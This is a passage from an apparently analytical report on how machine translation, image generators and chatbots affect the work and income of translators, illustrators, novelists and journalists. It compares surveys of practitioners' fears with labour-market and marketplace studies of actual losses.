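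The number of edits is also a poor guide to how long post-editing takes. If the machine drops a "not", the correction takes a second, but the translator finds the error only by reading both texts closely. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, told the Financial Times that thorough post-editing is "two or three times harder than pure translation work". If he is even partly right, translators must either accept much lower hourly pay or check less carefully. Many experienced translators told the newspaper that they refuse the work, and less skilled people are taking it instead.

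Translation rates in China have fallen too, though it is unclear by how much. *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), follows four translators. It puts ordinary written work at 150 to 200 yuan per thousand characters, compared with 350 to 500 in earlier years, and the cheapest jobs at 30 or 40. But the earlier figure is what one company owner charged for premium work in 2017, so the comparison probably exaggerates the fall. The article also reports that some agencies no longer pay for repeated text.

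Each correction a post-editor makes pairs a machine error with a human fix, which is good training data for the next system. Agencies don't pay for this data, and *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) calls this a problem of unwaged labour. It seems likely to add to translators' resentment, since they are helping to improve the product that lowers their rates.

Translators do not necessarily dislike the technology. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) found that translators have uses for generative AI, but that agencies often deploy it so that the translator only "fixes" a text the agency regards as nearly finished. The harm appears to come more from how agencies design the job around the tool than from the tool itself.

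### What translators say in their own surveys

For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (2026), Bowker and Rodrigues of Université Laval invited all of the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's professional association to complete a survey in November and December 2025. Only 175 completed it, although up to 307 answered some questions. Of the 197 who answered a question about whether they were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI translation tools, 29.4% said yes, 17.8% were undecided and 52.8% said no.

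Of the same people, 44% had mixed feelings about the use of AI in the profession, over a quarter were positive and just over a fifth were negative. A translator can find the tools useful and still expect them to end her career, so a question about attitudes to AI is a poor measure of how threatened translators feel.

Surveys in other countries give lower figures for people wanting to leave. In the British survey, 66% agreed that they would stay for at least five more years. In a French one from 2022, 9% were considering a change of career. Bowker and Rodrigues warn that the surveys used different questions, and the French answers mostly predate ChatGPT. Translators reported less work in the 2025 and 2026 editions of the European Language Industry Survey, the largest regular survey of the trade in Europe, with an upturn in entertainment, arts and culture. *Most Profitable Languages for Translators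 in 2026*, a blog post by the translation company BeTranslated, cites the 2025 edition as finding that 27% of freelancers did almost nothing but post-editing and that 23% were considering giving up freelancing.

Members of Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists look more confident, but they were asked about the value of language skills rather than fears for their income. Hebblethwaite, the institute's head of membership, reports a poll that asked whether AI would reduce the importance of high-level language skills, on a scale from 0 (it will) to 100 (the skills will stay important). The median answer was 67.5 and the mean 59, and 38% of respondents scored below 50. One respondent, whose turnover had fallen to a third of its 2023 level, was leaving the trade and said that clients wanted cheap and fast work whatever translators believed.

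A separate poll by the institute found that, for the first time, more respondents use generative AI than don't. Hebblethwaite reports in *Generative AI, one year on* that the most common uses are research and terminology, that very few respondents draft translations with it, and that a third have never used it. Many of those who refuse to use it object on ethical or environmental grounds. Linguists who choose for themselves how to use AI therefore mostly don't use it to draft translations, which is the first task agencies give it.

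The Society of Authors' January 2024 figures for translators are based on replies from only 78 of the more than 900 translators in the society, according to Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation*. About 28 of the 78 had already lost work.

The other surveys also relied on volunteers, so they probably have the same bias towards people in trouble. There is still some evidence that translators' responses do vary. Mao and Zheng (2026) point out in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?* that translators respond to the technology differently depending on how well they know it and how confident they are in their own skills.

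### Why a novelist's translator and a court interpreter fear different things

Literary translators have so far lost less to AI than commercial ones. *Fairness in Publishing*, a March 2026 report by the writers' organisation PEN America, draws on interviews with 17 translators and 20 editors. It concludes that AI is mostly affecting non-literary translators, from those who handle business documents to those who adapt video games. Literary translators' pay was low before AI arrived. A common rate is 12 to 16 cents a word, and only 11.5% of the literary translators in a 2022 Authors Guild survey earned all their income from translation.

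AI can hurt literary translators by taking this second income. A translator who lives on contracts and brochures while working on novels can't afford to keep translating novels once machines do the commercial work, and young translators probably depend on that work most. Publishers that don't need the best translation can also use AI instead of hiring a translator. In July 2025 a company called GlobeScribe began offering to translate whole books for $100. At 13 cents a word, the average in the Authors Guild survey, a human translation of an 80,000-word novel would cost $10,400.

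In January 2026 the romance publisher Harlequin replaced many of its French translators with AI tools and freelance post-editors, Publishers Weekly reported. Peng may well be right that no reputable publisher would print unedited machine output, but Harlequin's example suggests that publishers could have the output edited and still cut most of the translator's job. Literary translators' fears therefore seem greater than their losses for now, and the losses seem most likely to catch up in genre fiction.

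Commercial translators have the most direct evidence for their fears, and post-editing is only part of it. Sara Robertson, chief executive of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting, writes in ITI's *CIOL Linguists' Voices* (2026) that many people who once hired professionals now believe they can produce a usable translation themselves. Those clients never reach an agency, so rate cards don't show their departure. The market also seems to be splitting. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a lower end under threat, with anecdotal reports of people leaving the industry, while demand for high-quality translators continues at the premium end.

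Legal translators fall on both sides of that split. Respondents to the institute's poll thought sworn and certified translation fairly safe, because someone has to accept legal liability for the text and a machine can't. But this protects only work on documents that need a signature. A company that wants to know roughly what a foreign contract says doesn't need a sworn version, and the translator whose agencies halved their rates works partly on legal texts.

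Interpreters, who work with speech, also felt safer in that poll, especially those who work face to face. So far they have complained more about working conditions than about being replaced. *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that staff at LanguageLine Solutions, an American interpreting company, still have their jobs but describe heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout. In China, AI subtitles have taken small and medium-sized events from interpreters, and 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reports that orders have fallen by 20% or more. One company owner in the Huxiu article now charges up to 8,000 yuan a day for medical interpreting, compared with 3,500 in 2017. The pandemic had already halved her company's income before AI tools spread, so some of the loss is not due to AI.

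### What has happened to the jobs

The best-known estimate of jobs lost to machine translation comes from a 2025 study by Llanos-Paredes and Frey at Oxford University. They compared interest in Google Translate across 695 local labour markets in the United States after the app came out in 2010. Translator employment did worse in areas with more interest. Frey puts the shortfall at about 28,000 jobs between 2010 and 2023, or roughly 40 per area. Demand for foreign language skills in other occupations, including Spanish, Chinese and German, also weakened in areas with more machine translation.

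Secondary accounts differ slightly on the size of the effect. Coconote, a site that publishes lecture notes, reports 0.7 percentage points less growth in translator employment for each 1% rise in machine translation use, while Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports a 0.71% drop in job growth. By Coconote's figure, if translator jobs grew by 10% in one city, they would grow by about 3% in a city where machine translation use rose 10% more.

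A simple comparison like this could mislead. A city with many recent immigrants might search for Google Translate often and also hire many interpreters, which would hide some of the damage. A city in decline might exaggerate it. The researchers therefore added an instrumental variable, a method that uses only the differences in Google Translate use that come from causes unrelated to local demand for translators. They also ran placebo tests, which repeat the analysis where machine translation should have no effect, to check that the method finds none. Both supported the result.

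The 28,000 are jobs that never appeared, not people who were dismissed. The data end in 2023, only about a year after ChatGPT's release, so they include little evidence about the newest systems. Bureau Works, a translation software company, objects that ordinary people search for Google Translate to read a web page, while the large companies that buy most translation go through suppliers and long contracts. The objection has some force, but the company has an interest in the answer, and the instrumental variable was meant partly to deal with such mismatches. The estimate may also be too low, because a comparison between cities can't detect a loss that hits all of them equally, such as when a national agency stops using translators everywhere at once.

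More recent figures from the Financial Times are worse. Translators' share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak, after falling markedly in the past five years, and their typical pay is consistently below the national average for the first time. If total employment had grown by 5% since the peak, a 20% fall in share would mean about 16% fewer translators. The fall began before ChatGPT, so language models did not cause all of it. These figures cover only employees, and freelancers have probably done worse.

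New translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, according to data from the Oxford Internet Institute. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research in which translators on freelance platforms did fewer tasks and earned less after ChatGPT, while web developers did more and earned more, which suggests that a general slump in freelance work doesn't fully explain the fall. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* found that Google's earlier switch to neural translation also reduced human translation jobs on an online marketplace, with larger losses for analytical texts than for cultural or emotional ones. This pattern resembles the present divide between commercial and literary work.

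Some evidence is reassuring, but it is out of date. In April 2023, Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* reported that translation apps had not reduced job postings for language professionals. The OECD paper that featured this data, *Not lost in translation*, covered vacancies from 2015 to 2019, before any of the current systems existed.

Canada's Translation Bureau, the main employer of the country's translators, plans to cut a quarter of its staff by 2030. In China, the number of people working in translation, about 6.87 million, is still growing by 0.9% a year, even though the industry's output fell in 2025. 樊 also reports Peng's caution that the output figure leaves out technology companies that now sell AI translation. This omission should reassure the industry more than translators, because the missing revenue goes to the companies that replace them.

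### Whether the fear fits the losses

The fall in US pay and the reports of halved rates since the Society of Authors' survey mostly match the fears of the translators it surveyed. The comparison is loose because no survey has followed the same translators from prediction to outcome.

The belief that the profession will disappear is harder to support. A fall of almost a fifth in employment share is serious, but it took more than a decade of improving machine translation, and premium, certified and face-to-face work has held up better than the rest. The 29.4% in Quebec who are thinking of leaving is close to the share of posts that Canada's Translation Bureau plans to cut, although the first figure describes intentions and the second a single employer. Faith in the skill itself, reflected in the Chartered Institute's median of 67.5, may be too optimistic about the market, since clients have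 shown they will buy worse translations if they are cheap enough.

The surveys may understate fear among newcomers, who seem to have lost the most. Beginners used to practise on simple, low-paid texts, and AI now translates many of those. 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) describes a loop in which clients choose only translators with years of experience, so new ones never gain any. In Quebec, nearly half of the 48 respondents in a position to supervise students had become less willing to do so or had stopped. Only 18 of the 186 people who gave their experience in that survey had five years or less in the trade, and people who gave up before they started don't belong to a professional association.

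## Illustrators and image generators

Illustrators had much less time than translators to get used to machine competition, because the first image generators good enough to worry them arrived within a few months of each other in 2022.

### What the buyer gets

An image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture within seconds. Most generators start from random visual noise and adjust it step by step until it fits the prompt, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. A buyer can generate thirty versions of a fox in a raincoat and keep one. NovelAI, a generator for anime and manga art, starts at $10 a month. The University of Sydney (2025) calls image generators "style engines" when discussing a ChatGPT update that people used to make their selfies look like films by the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli.

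Buyers who need a single picture and don't mind who made it are the most likely to switch to image generators. This best describes people who license ready-made stock images from online libraries. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) gives the example of a journalist who needs a picture of a woman filling up her car for an article on petrol prices.

Image generators suit comics least, because a character's hair and clothes have to stay the same from panel to panel. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, the largest sharing site for anime and manga art. In November 2022, a month after NovelAI launched its image generator, about 22% of Pixiv's new illustration posts were AI-generated, compared with 4% of comic posts. Newer generators give users more control, so comic artists are probably less protected than they were. British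 comic artists now report losing work to AI too, according to Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*.

Commissioned work falls somewhere in between. Clients now produce for themselves some of the early pictures that settle what a job should look like. In a 2026 survey by the Association of Illustrators, the British trade body, 62% of respondents had received AI-generated images in a brief or mood board, and clients had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw one, according to the Beijing News. An illustrator who redraws a client's AI image is in much the same position as a translator who corrects a machine translation, since many of the choices are already made in the machine's version.

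Advertising and other corporate work also seems to be shrinking. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei and a freelancers' association surveyed about 300 visual creators in March and April 2026. Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports that 22% of them said generative AI had cut their income in the past year, mainly through fewer corporate orders. AI's effect on editorial illustration, drawn for newspapers and magazines, is harder to judge because that work had other problems. One illustrator quoted in Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* blames budget cuts, closures and magazines moving to social media.

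Darren Di Lieto, who wrote a 2025 report on illustrators' working lives, thought children's publishing still looked strong (The Daily Cartoonist, 2025). The pressure on it comes from outside the established publishers. Macquarie University's *Bedtime stories by ChatGPT?* describes a boom in AI-generated children's books, including services that turn a family's photos into a customised story. Parents who buy these stories don't commission illustrators, but they may buy fewer picture books.

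### Consent and imitation

Illustrators have two grievances beyond ordinary competition. AI companies trained image generators on artists' work without asking or paying, and users can prompt the generators to imitate a living artist by name. Translators have something like the first grievance, because their corrections train the next translation system. The second applies less to them, because few clients ask for a manual in a particular translator's style.

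In *AI and copyright*, an essay from early 2025, the picture-book writer and illustrator Chris Haughton describes asking the image generator Midjourney for a squirrel in his own style. It first produced a photorealistic squirrel wearing his glasses. After he explained that he meant his art, it returned pictures with his colours, shapes and backgrounds, which looked to him like something he might draw on a bad day. He then searched Have I Been Trained?, a website where artists can look for their pictures in training data, and found thousands of his own, including one book cover that appeared 88 times. The site searches public datasets rather than Midjourney's own records, but the squirrel pictures are decent evidence that Midjourney was trained on his work too.

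Imitation mainly threatens Haughton's income, because a publisher that can get a passable Haughton squirrel for a few pounds has less reason to commission him. His objection to the training is that it was unjust. It concerns something AI companies have already done, and it would stand even if he never lost a commission. A generator trained only on licensed pictures would remove this injustice but could still take commissions from him.

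Kim and colleagues describe an objection from Megumi Ishitani, a director of the anime series *One Piece*, that AI pictures in the Ghibli style tarnish the studio. Hardly anyone who made a Ghibli-style selfie would otherwise have hired Studio Ghibli, so the complaint is about imitation and has little to do with lost income. Haughton connects imitation to income, arguing that the generators are only as valuable as the work they learned from, so the people who made that work should share in the proceeds.

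Imitation of an artist's style is harder to take to court than use of the artist's work. Williams's *AI and Artists’ IP* describes how artists have sued the makers of image generators for using their work "without consent, credit, or compensation". Those lawsuits also cover output in the style of named artists, according to Creative Commons' *The Complex World of Style, Copyright, and Generative AI* (2023). But after an AI image appeared in the style of the American illustrator Jason Seiler, a law professor said in ABC7 Chicago's *Wheaton illustrator says AI ripped off his unique style* that copyright may or may not protect a style. A claim normally needs a particular work that the new image resembles, and Seiler had never drawn the person in the picture. An illustrator can therefore lose commissions to an imitation and have no clear claim. Some generators now refuse to copy a living artist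 by name, which may help.

Paying artists for their data might not protect their income. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that sells both creators' work and AI-generated content. If the platform doesn't pay for training data, it sells as much AI content as it can without driving the weaker creator away. A payment gives that creator another reason to stay, so the platform can sell more AI content. An artist could receive fair pay for her pictures and lose more of her customers as a result.

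### What illustrators and authors report

The Association of Illustrators' survey is the most detailed recent evidence on illustrators. In 2026, 46% of its 549 respondents said they had already lost work because a client chose to use generative AI, up from 32% in 2025.

Over half of the Association's respondents said their illustration income had fallen in the past 12 months, and 22% reported a fall of more than half. Among respondents who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the amount, over half put the loss at £2,500 or more in a year, and almost a quarter at £10,000 or more. Of the respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others. According to the Beijing News, the Association cautions against attributing all of the lost income to AI, because illustrators also face a weak economy and a long squeeze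 on creative budgets.

The sample for the Association of Illustrators' survey *AI and the Future of Illustration* probably leans towards people who have lost work. The invitation opened with a list of harms, including reduced fees and style imitation, and said the answers would support campaigning and talks with government, though it also asked unaffected illustrators to respond. With 549 people, the sampling error is about four points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 14-point rise, but a change in who answered could explain part of it.

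Illustrators also often can't know why they didn't get a commission. Clients who generate their own images rarely tell them, which would make the 46% too low. Some illustrators may blame AI for a job that went to a cheaper colleague, which would make the figure too high.

Liang and colleagues asked more about consent in their Macquarie University survey of 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors, conducted in November and December 2024. Only about 50 were illustrators, most of whom also wrote, so the results mainly describe writers.

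| | Association of Illustrators, UK, 2026 | Liang and colleagues, Australia, late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Have lost work to generative AI | 46% | 7% certain, another 18% possibly |
| Have faced pressure for lower fees | 31% | 1% certain, another 6% possibly |
| Think AI could replace or substantially shrink their current work | not given | 70% |
| Want companies to get permission before training | 98% | not given |
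| Think training without pay is unfair | not given | 91% |
| Would refuse to let AI train on their existing work, paid or unpaid | not given | 79% |

The first three rows are about income and the last three are mostly about injustice. It seems likely that British illustrators lost more work than Australian authors, but the two surveys differ too much in date, country and profession to show this. Within each survey, many more people object to the training than report losses. At least 52% of the Association's respondents want companies to ask permission but have not, as far as they know, lost work to AI (98 minus 46). In Australia, at least 21% think unpaid training is unfair but do not think AI might threaten their own work (91 minus 70).

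Liang and colleagues argue that the refusals aren't only about money. If they were, authors should have been more willing to license old works than new ones, or to accept if the payment was high enough. But 79% refused for existing works and 77% for future ones. This seems to conflict with Haughton's belief that many creators would be very happy for AI companies to use their work if they were paid. Refusing can also make economic sense, though. About half of those willing to sell set a minimum of $1,000 or more, but someone who expects a model to take years of commissions has good reason to turn down a one-off payment of $1,000. The novelist Laura Jean McKay was concerned about livelihoods when she compared a request for permission to "being asked to sign our own death warrant".

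Surveys don't clearly separate illustrators' concerns about consent from their concerns about lost income, because a general question about AI picks up both and the organisations that run the surveys campaign on both. US law also links the two. Training on copyrighted work needs no permission if it counts as fair use, which depends partly on whether the result damages the market for the original. Artists who want to win the argument about consent therefore have a reason to stress lost income.

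### What happened on image marketplaces

Studies of online marketplaces avoid these problems by recording what artists uploaded or sold. Goldberg and Lam examined one of the largest stock-image platforms, which has almost half a billion images and videos. In December 2022 it began accepting AI images if sellers labelled them. Because of legal concerns, it kept them out of many subject areas where they might show brand names. Goldberg and Lam compared the areas that opened with those that stayed closed, before and after the change. The platform charges the same price for every image, so the effects appear in the number of images and sales.

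In the areas that opened, the number of active artists rose by 88% and the number of new images by 78%, or about 4,900 a month. Artists who didn't use AI left at a rate of about 23%, and the number of images made without AI fell by about 800 a month, roughly 13% of the earlier total. Total sales rose by 39%, while sales of images made without AI fell substantially. Sales per new image therefore fell by about a fifth (1.39/1.78 = 0.78).

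Artists who didn't use AI did better with pictures of people, possibly because an image showing someone's likeness needs a signed release, which is harder to get for a generated face. They did worst in small, specialised subjects, where production became almost entirely AI-generated. The platform also sells photographs, so the 23% figure doesn't cover illustrators alone. Artists who left the open areas may also have moved to the closed ones, which would exaggerate the gap. Goldberg and Lam don't think their findings justify a ban, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, but Goldberg notes that the findings are relevant to whether artists should be compensated for training data.

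In the newest study, from May 2026, Kim and colleagues compared illustrators with comic artists on Pixiv before and after NovelAI launched its image generator on 3 October 2022. They left out artists who had switched to AI, fewer than 0.5% of those already on the site. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists', and by 14.3% for those who linked to paid subscriptions or other commercial sites. The effect was also disproportionately large among the most productive 1%, so studies of only popular artists may overstate the average damage.

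Kim and colleagues' results suggest that competition from AI caused a good part of the fall in illustrators' uploads. They measured how heavily AI had moved into each franchise that illustrators draw, such as Pokémon, by dividing the number of AI posts after the launch by the number of non-AI posts before it. Uploads fell more where this ratio was higher, and so did bookmarks, the site's measure of viewers' attention. The most exposed illustrators avoided the tags that AI posts used most and began drawing a wider range of franchises. Illustrators could also have uploaded less out of protest or to keep their pictures out of training data. Earlier research found that photographers uploaded less when their pictures went into AI training.

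These figures measure uploads, not income, though illustrators on Pixiv depend on attention to sell subscriptions. Comic artists faced some AI competition too, so the true effect on illustrators may be larger than 10%.

An earlier study, *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023), found a more mixed picture in 197,068 records from a Chinese platform where customers commission freelance artists. An anime image model leaked, which affected anime commissions but not other styles. Anime prices fell, but orders and total revenue rose. Whether the typical artist gained depends on how many newcomers shared the extra revenue and, as with translators who post-edit, on how much faster AI made the work.

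### Illustrators who use the tools

In the early studies, few established illustrators had adopted image generators. By January 2024, 12% of the Society of Authors' illustrators had used generative AI. In the Australian survey, 75 people had used it professionally, about 21 of them to help with illustration.

Surveys of creative workers in general show far more use of AI. In *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, May (2026) covers a survey of 1,033 creatives by Envato, which sells stock images and AI tools. The survey found that 58% use AI every day and over half don't tell their clients that they use it, but only one in four reports any financial gain.

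The reasons people give for using AI are mostly about quality and ideas. In Adobe's *Creatives say AI is helping them meet growing demand for content* (2026), nearly nine in ten of more than 400 creative professionals said generative AI had improved their work. One, who works in animation, said it had added depth to their illustrations. Makridis's research, summarised by the Association for Cultural Economics International, finds that artists use AI disproportionately for support in the early stages of a project. Adobe and Envato both sell AI tools, and their samples probably include many designers and marketers, so their figures are a poor guide to how many illustrators use AI. The results still suggest that even illustrators who like the tools shouldn't expect to earn more from them.

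### How well the fear matches the losses

Illustrators were right to expect damage, and the evidence is strongest in stock images and fan art. The size of the losses across the whole trade is much less clear. *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the US has lost 200,000 creative and media jobs since ChatGPT's release, but this is a raw trend across many occupations and doesn't show that AI caused the losses.

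In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, Makridis compared US artistic occupations that were more and less exposed to AI and found little sign that it had reduced earnings through 2023. But the study measured exposure to language models, so it provides little evidence about how image generators affect illustrators.

Median earnings rose for full-time illustrators in the US and UK and fell for part-timers, according to The Daily Cartoonist. *The Market for Imperfection*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that some illustrators and agencies thrived in 2025. It seems likely that losses fall hardest on people who sell interchangeable pictures or rely on illustration for part of their income, while clients keep paying for artists whose work they specifically want.

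The Association's 46% is well below the 78% who told the Society of Authors in January 2024 that they expected harm to their income. The two questions differed, but the gap could close. The best marketplace studies examine changes made in late 2022, when generators were much worse than they are now, so they probably understate what illustrators face today. Illustrators' fears have so far been more accurate than the ILO's 2025 index, which labels visual artists "not exposed".

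## Writers and chatbots

Writers seemed much calmer than illustrators when generative AI arrived. Alberto Romero, who writes a newsletter about AI, tried to explain the difference in early 2023 in *Why Generative AI Angers Artists but Not Writers*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge. He thought artists were angry and afraid, while writers were learning to use the new tools, dismissing them or ignoring them.

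Romero gave two reasons. The first was that style is easier to recognise in pictures than in prose. Most people can spot a Cubist influence at a glance, but it takes a trained reader to recognise a Hemingway sentence. So when someone types an illustrator's name into an image generator, the copying is obvious, while imitating a writer with a chatbot matters less. The second was that people tolerate mistakes in pictures more than in text. The illustrator Hollie Mengert, whose work a Reddit user had used without her consent to train an image model, said she didn't see herself in the results. But most people aren't illustrators and would accept them. Readers notice a misspelled word, an invented fact or an incoherent character straight away, so a chatbot has to be more accurate than an image generator before its work is good enough to sell.

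The second reason protects writers only while chatbots keep making mistakes that readers notice. Romero's example was that ChatGPT couldn't write a chapter of a fantasy novel with consistent characters. That is a weak defence in 2026, when novels containing a lot of AI text sell in the tens of thousands. Romero had no data and presented the essay as exploratory. One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that many writers draw a salary or sell to publications they know, while artists often make a picture first and hope someone buys it.

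Fiction writers were at first less worried about AI than illustrators, but this did not last. In the Society of Authors' January 2024 survey, 65% of fiction writers expected AI to harm their income, compared with 78% of illustrators. By spring 2025, 85% of British novelists in a different survey expected AI to harm their income. The two samples differ, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but writers had clearly become more worried.

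### Novelists

The 85% comes from a survey by Clementine Collett, described in the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, which came out in November 2025. Collett surveyed 258 published novelists and 74 industry insiders, of whom 32 were literary agents and 42 worked in fiction publishing, between February and May 2025. Among the novelists:

- 51% thought AI was likely to end up replacing their work entirely.
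- 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income.
- 85% expected it to push down their future income.
- 59% said they knew that AI companies had trained models on their work without permission or payment.

At least 34% of the novelists (85 minus 51) therefore expect to earn less without expecting AI to replace them. The wording of the question matters a lot. In the Australian survey by Liang and colleagues, 70% said yes to a question that also covered work that AI might only shrink.

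Even a random sample of 258 would have a margin of error of about six points, and novelists who worry about AI were probably more willing to answer questions about it. Nine in ten were published by traditional houses, so the results are weak evidence about self-published authors, who compete most directly with AI-generated books. Novels rarely provide a full living. The median British author earned £7,000 from writing in 2022, and many novelists depend on other work, such as freelance copywriting or translation. Some of the 39% lost that other work rather than sales of their novels, so the figure partly reflects losses in commercial writing.

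Survey respondents saw large differences in risk between genres. Of all 332, 66% rated romance authors as "extremely threatened", 61% said the same of thriller writers and 60% of crime writers. They rated literary fiction the least at risk. These ratings include opinions about other people's prospects, and a literary agent's view of romance writers counts as much as a romance writer's own.

### Flooding and imitation

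A company that needs a product description usually doesn't care who writes it, so it can replace a copywriter with a chatbot. Novelists are harder to replace, because publishers sign particular authors and many readers look for names they know. Large publishers still seem wary of machine-written novels. Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found that it was largely AI-generated, and Pan Macmillan's head of AI assured authors that human creativity is precious (Lloyd, *Response to Dr Clementine Collett's report*). The novelist Tracy Chevalier expects publishers to accept AI novels eventually to save money, since they pay no advance or royalties on them.

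But a novelist can lose income even if no publisher replaces her with AI. If many more books compete for the same readers, each book sells less on average. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) lists competition from AI-generated books and imitations sold under real authors' names among the reasons novelists had lost income. Some novelists also found bad online reviews that mixed up names and characters, which they took as signs that AI had written the reviews.

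In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector over the full text of a random sample of 14,419 self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched the books to daily Amazon sales. The detector classed more than a quarter of the text as AI-written in 20% of the books. None of the books disclosed any use of AI.

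These AI-heavy books earned 11.3% of the revenue, while the 62.9% of books with no detected AI text earned 72.5%. On average, an AI-heavy book earned about half as much as a book with no detected AI text. But the AI-heavy books' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026, and the best seller among them sold 80,431 copies.

AI-written books can flood the market even if each one sells poorly, though. One author, known as "Coral Hart", reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies in total. That is about 250 copies per novel, which would be a poor return on a year's writing but may be worthwhile if a novel takes only a few hours of prompting.

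The main finding is that the number of books selling in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold over the period, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. Part of this fall is probably due to the sample, which contains only books released since January 2023. It therefore starts almost empty and accumulates older books that barely sell any more. Even if authors had released books at a constant rate, the catalogue would have grown 13-fold in 13 quarters, compared with the reported 38.3-fold growth.

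A fairer test compares what books earned from pre-orders and their first 90 days on sale. In six of eight genres, this revenue was lower for books released in 2025 than for those released in 2023. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so weak AI books pulling down the average can't fully explain the decline. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, the genre group that AI reached latest and least, where revenue per book with no AI text rose by 35%. Books with no AI text held about 63% of the top 25 places when and where AI-heavy releases were most common, compared with 88% where they were rarest.

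The effect was stronger in genres with more titles on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers borrow from a shared pool, so every new AI book competes for the same borrows.

This is good evidence of dilution, but it is observational, so authors may be earning less partly because more people of every kind are self-publishing. AI detection is also imperfect, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how a text was produced. A book whose AI text the detector missed counts as having none. The sales data also came from one of the five biggest publishers, which have a stake in the findings.

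The genres that Collett's respondents thought most threatened match the sales data fairly well. AI-heavy books gained top-25 places most steeply in suspense romance, science fiction and crime. But Chakrabarty and colleagues studied self-published books, and most of Collett's novelists have traditional publishers. These novelists may lose less from a flood of AI books, or lose later, and neither study can show which.

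Chakrabarty and colleagues also found a kind of imitation that readers are unlikely to notice. They searched the best-selling books for rare phrases, defined as those found in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a very large snapshot of the internet. AI-heavy books contained more of these phrases than books with no AI text, and among AI-heavy books, the higher earners contained more. Romero may have been right that readers recognise a borrowed drawing style more easily than a borrowed sentence, but that doesn't protect the novelist who wrote the sentence, and it makes the copying harder to prove.

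Flooding also matters in court. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit over training AI on books, the judge said that market dilution could decide whether such training is fair use, but that the case lacked evidence of it. The US Justice Department has sided with the AI companies. According to Holloway in *News Summary*, it argued in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI that training is fair use, and that the market in danger is the American technology industry rather than publishing.

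Novelists may also suffer when readers try to avoid AI books. Some told Collett that being suspected of using AI could damage their reputation. Only 33% of the novelists use AI in their writing, mostly to look things up, and 97% felt "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels.

### Writers with employers and clients

AI exposure scores group most kinds of writers together. The US occupational classification puts people who write stories, scripts and advertisements under "writers and authors", though journalists and technical writers have their own groups. A novelist earns royalties and has her name on the cover, while a copywriter is paid by a client and usually gets no public credit. A technical writer, who writes manuals and help pages, is often an employee.

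*A.I. and the Writing Profession* (Gotham Ghostwriters, 2025) contains the broadest comparison between these trades. It surveyed 1,190 writing professionals and 291 fiction authors, and asked the professionals whether opportunities for writers would increase or decrease over the next five years.

| Main job | Use AI at least sometimes | Expect fewer opportunities | Expect more |
|---|---|---|---|
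| Speechwriters | 70% | 80% | 11% |
| Journalists | 44% | 77% | 11% |
| Non-fiction authors | 58% | 70% | 18% |
| Content marketing writers | 73% | 68% | 20% |
| Technical writers | 52% | 59% | 23% |

The agency recruited people through its sponsors, which included journalists' and speechwriters' associations, newsletters and a marketing company. It therefore reached each trade in a somewhat different way, so differences of a few points between trades mean little. The gap between speechwriters and technical writers is probably real, although some groups may contain only about 50 people.

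**Journalists.** The best sample of any kind of writer is in the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, which reports a broadly representative survey of 1,004 British journalists from August to November 2024. Of these, 62% saw AI as a large or very large threat to journalism, and 15% saw it as a large or very large opportunity. The question was about journalism, not the respondent's own job, and most were extremely concerned about AI's effect on public trust and accuracy.

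The available job data are more reassuring. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) compares online job advertisements for editorial and other roles at 30 American newspaper publishers before and after ChatGPT's release. Editorial advertisements did not drop suddenly, and their share of the total rose, when it should have fallen if chatbots were replacing reporters.

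Job advertisements don't show who was dismissed or how many posts publishers left unfilled. The main analysis also stops in May 2024, when Google began to put AI-written summaries above its search results. Both search and direct visits to the publishers' websites then fell. A newspaper that loses readers to AI summaries may cut reporters even if no chatbot can do their work, but Zhao and Berman's hiring results end too early to show whether this has happened.

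Newsroom jobs that consist of checking text may be in more danger. In *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers at news companies, one engineer said that some proofreaders had lost their jobs because the company had built its own version of ChatGPT. This is one anecdote, but proofreading is much closer to what chatbots do well than investigative reporting is.

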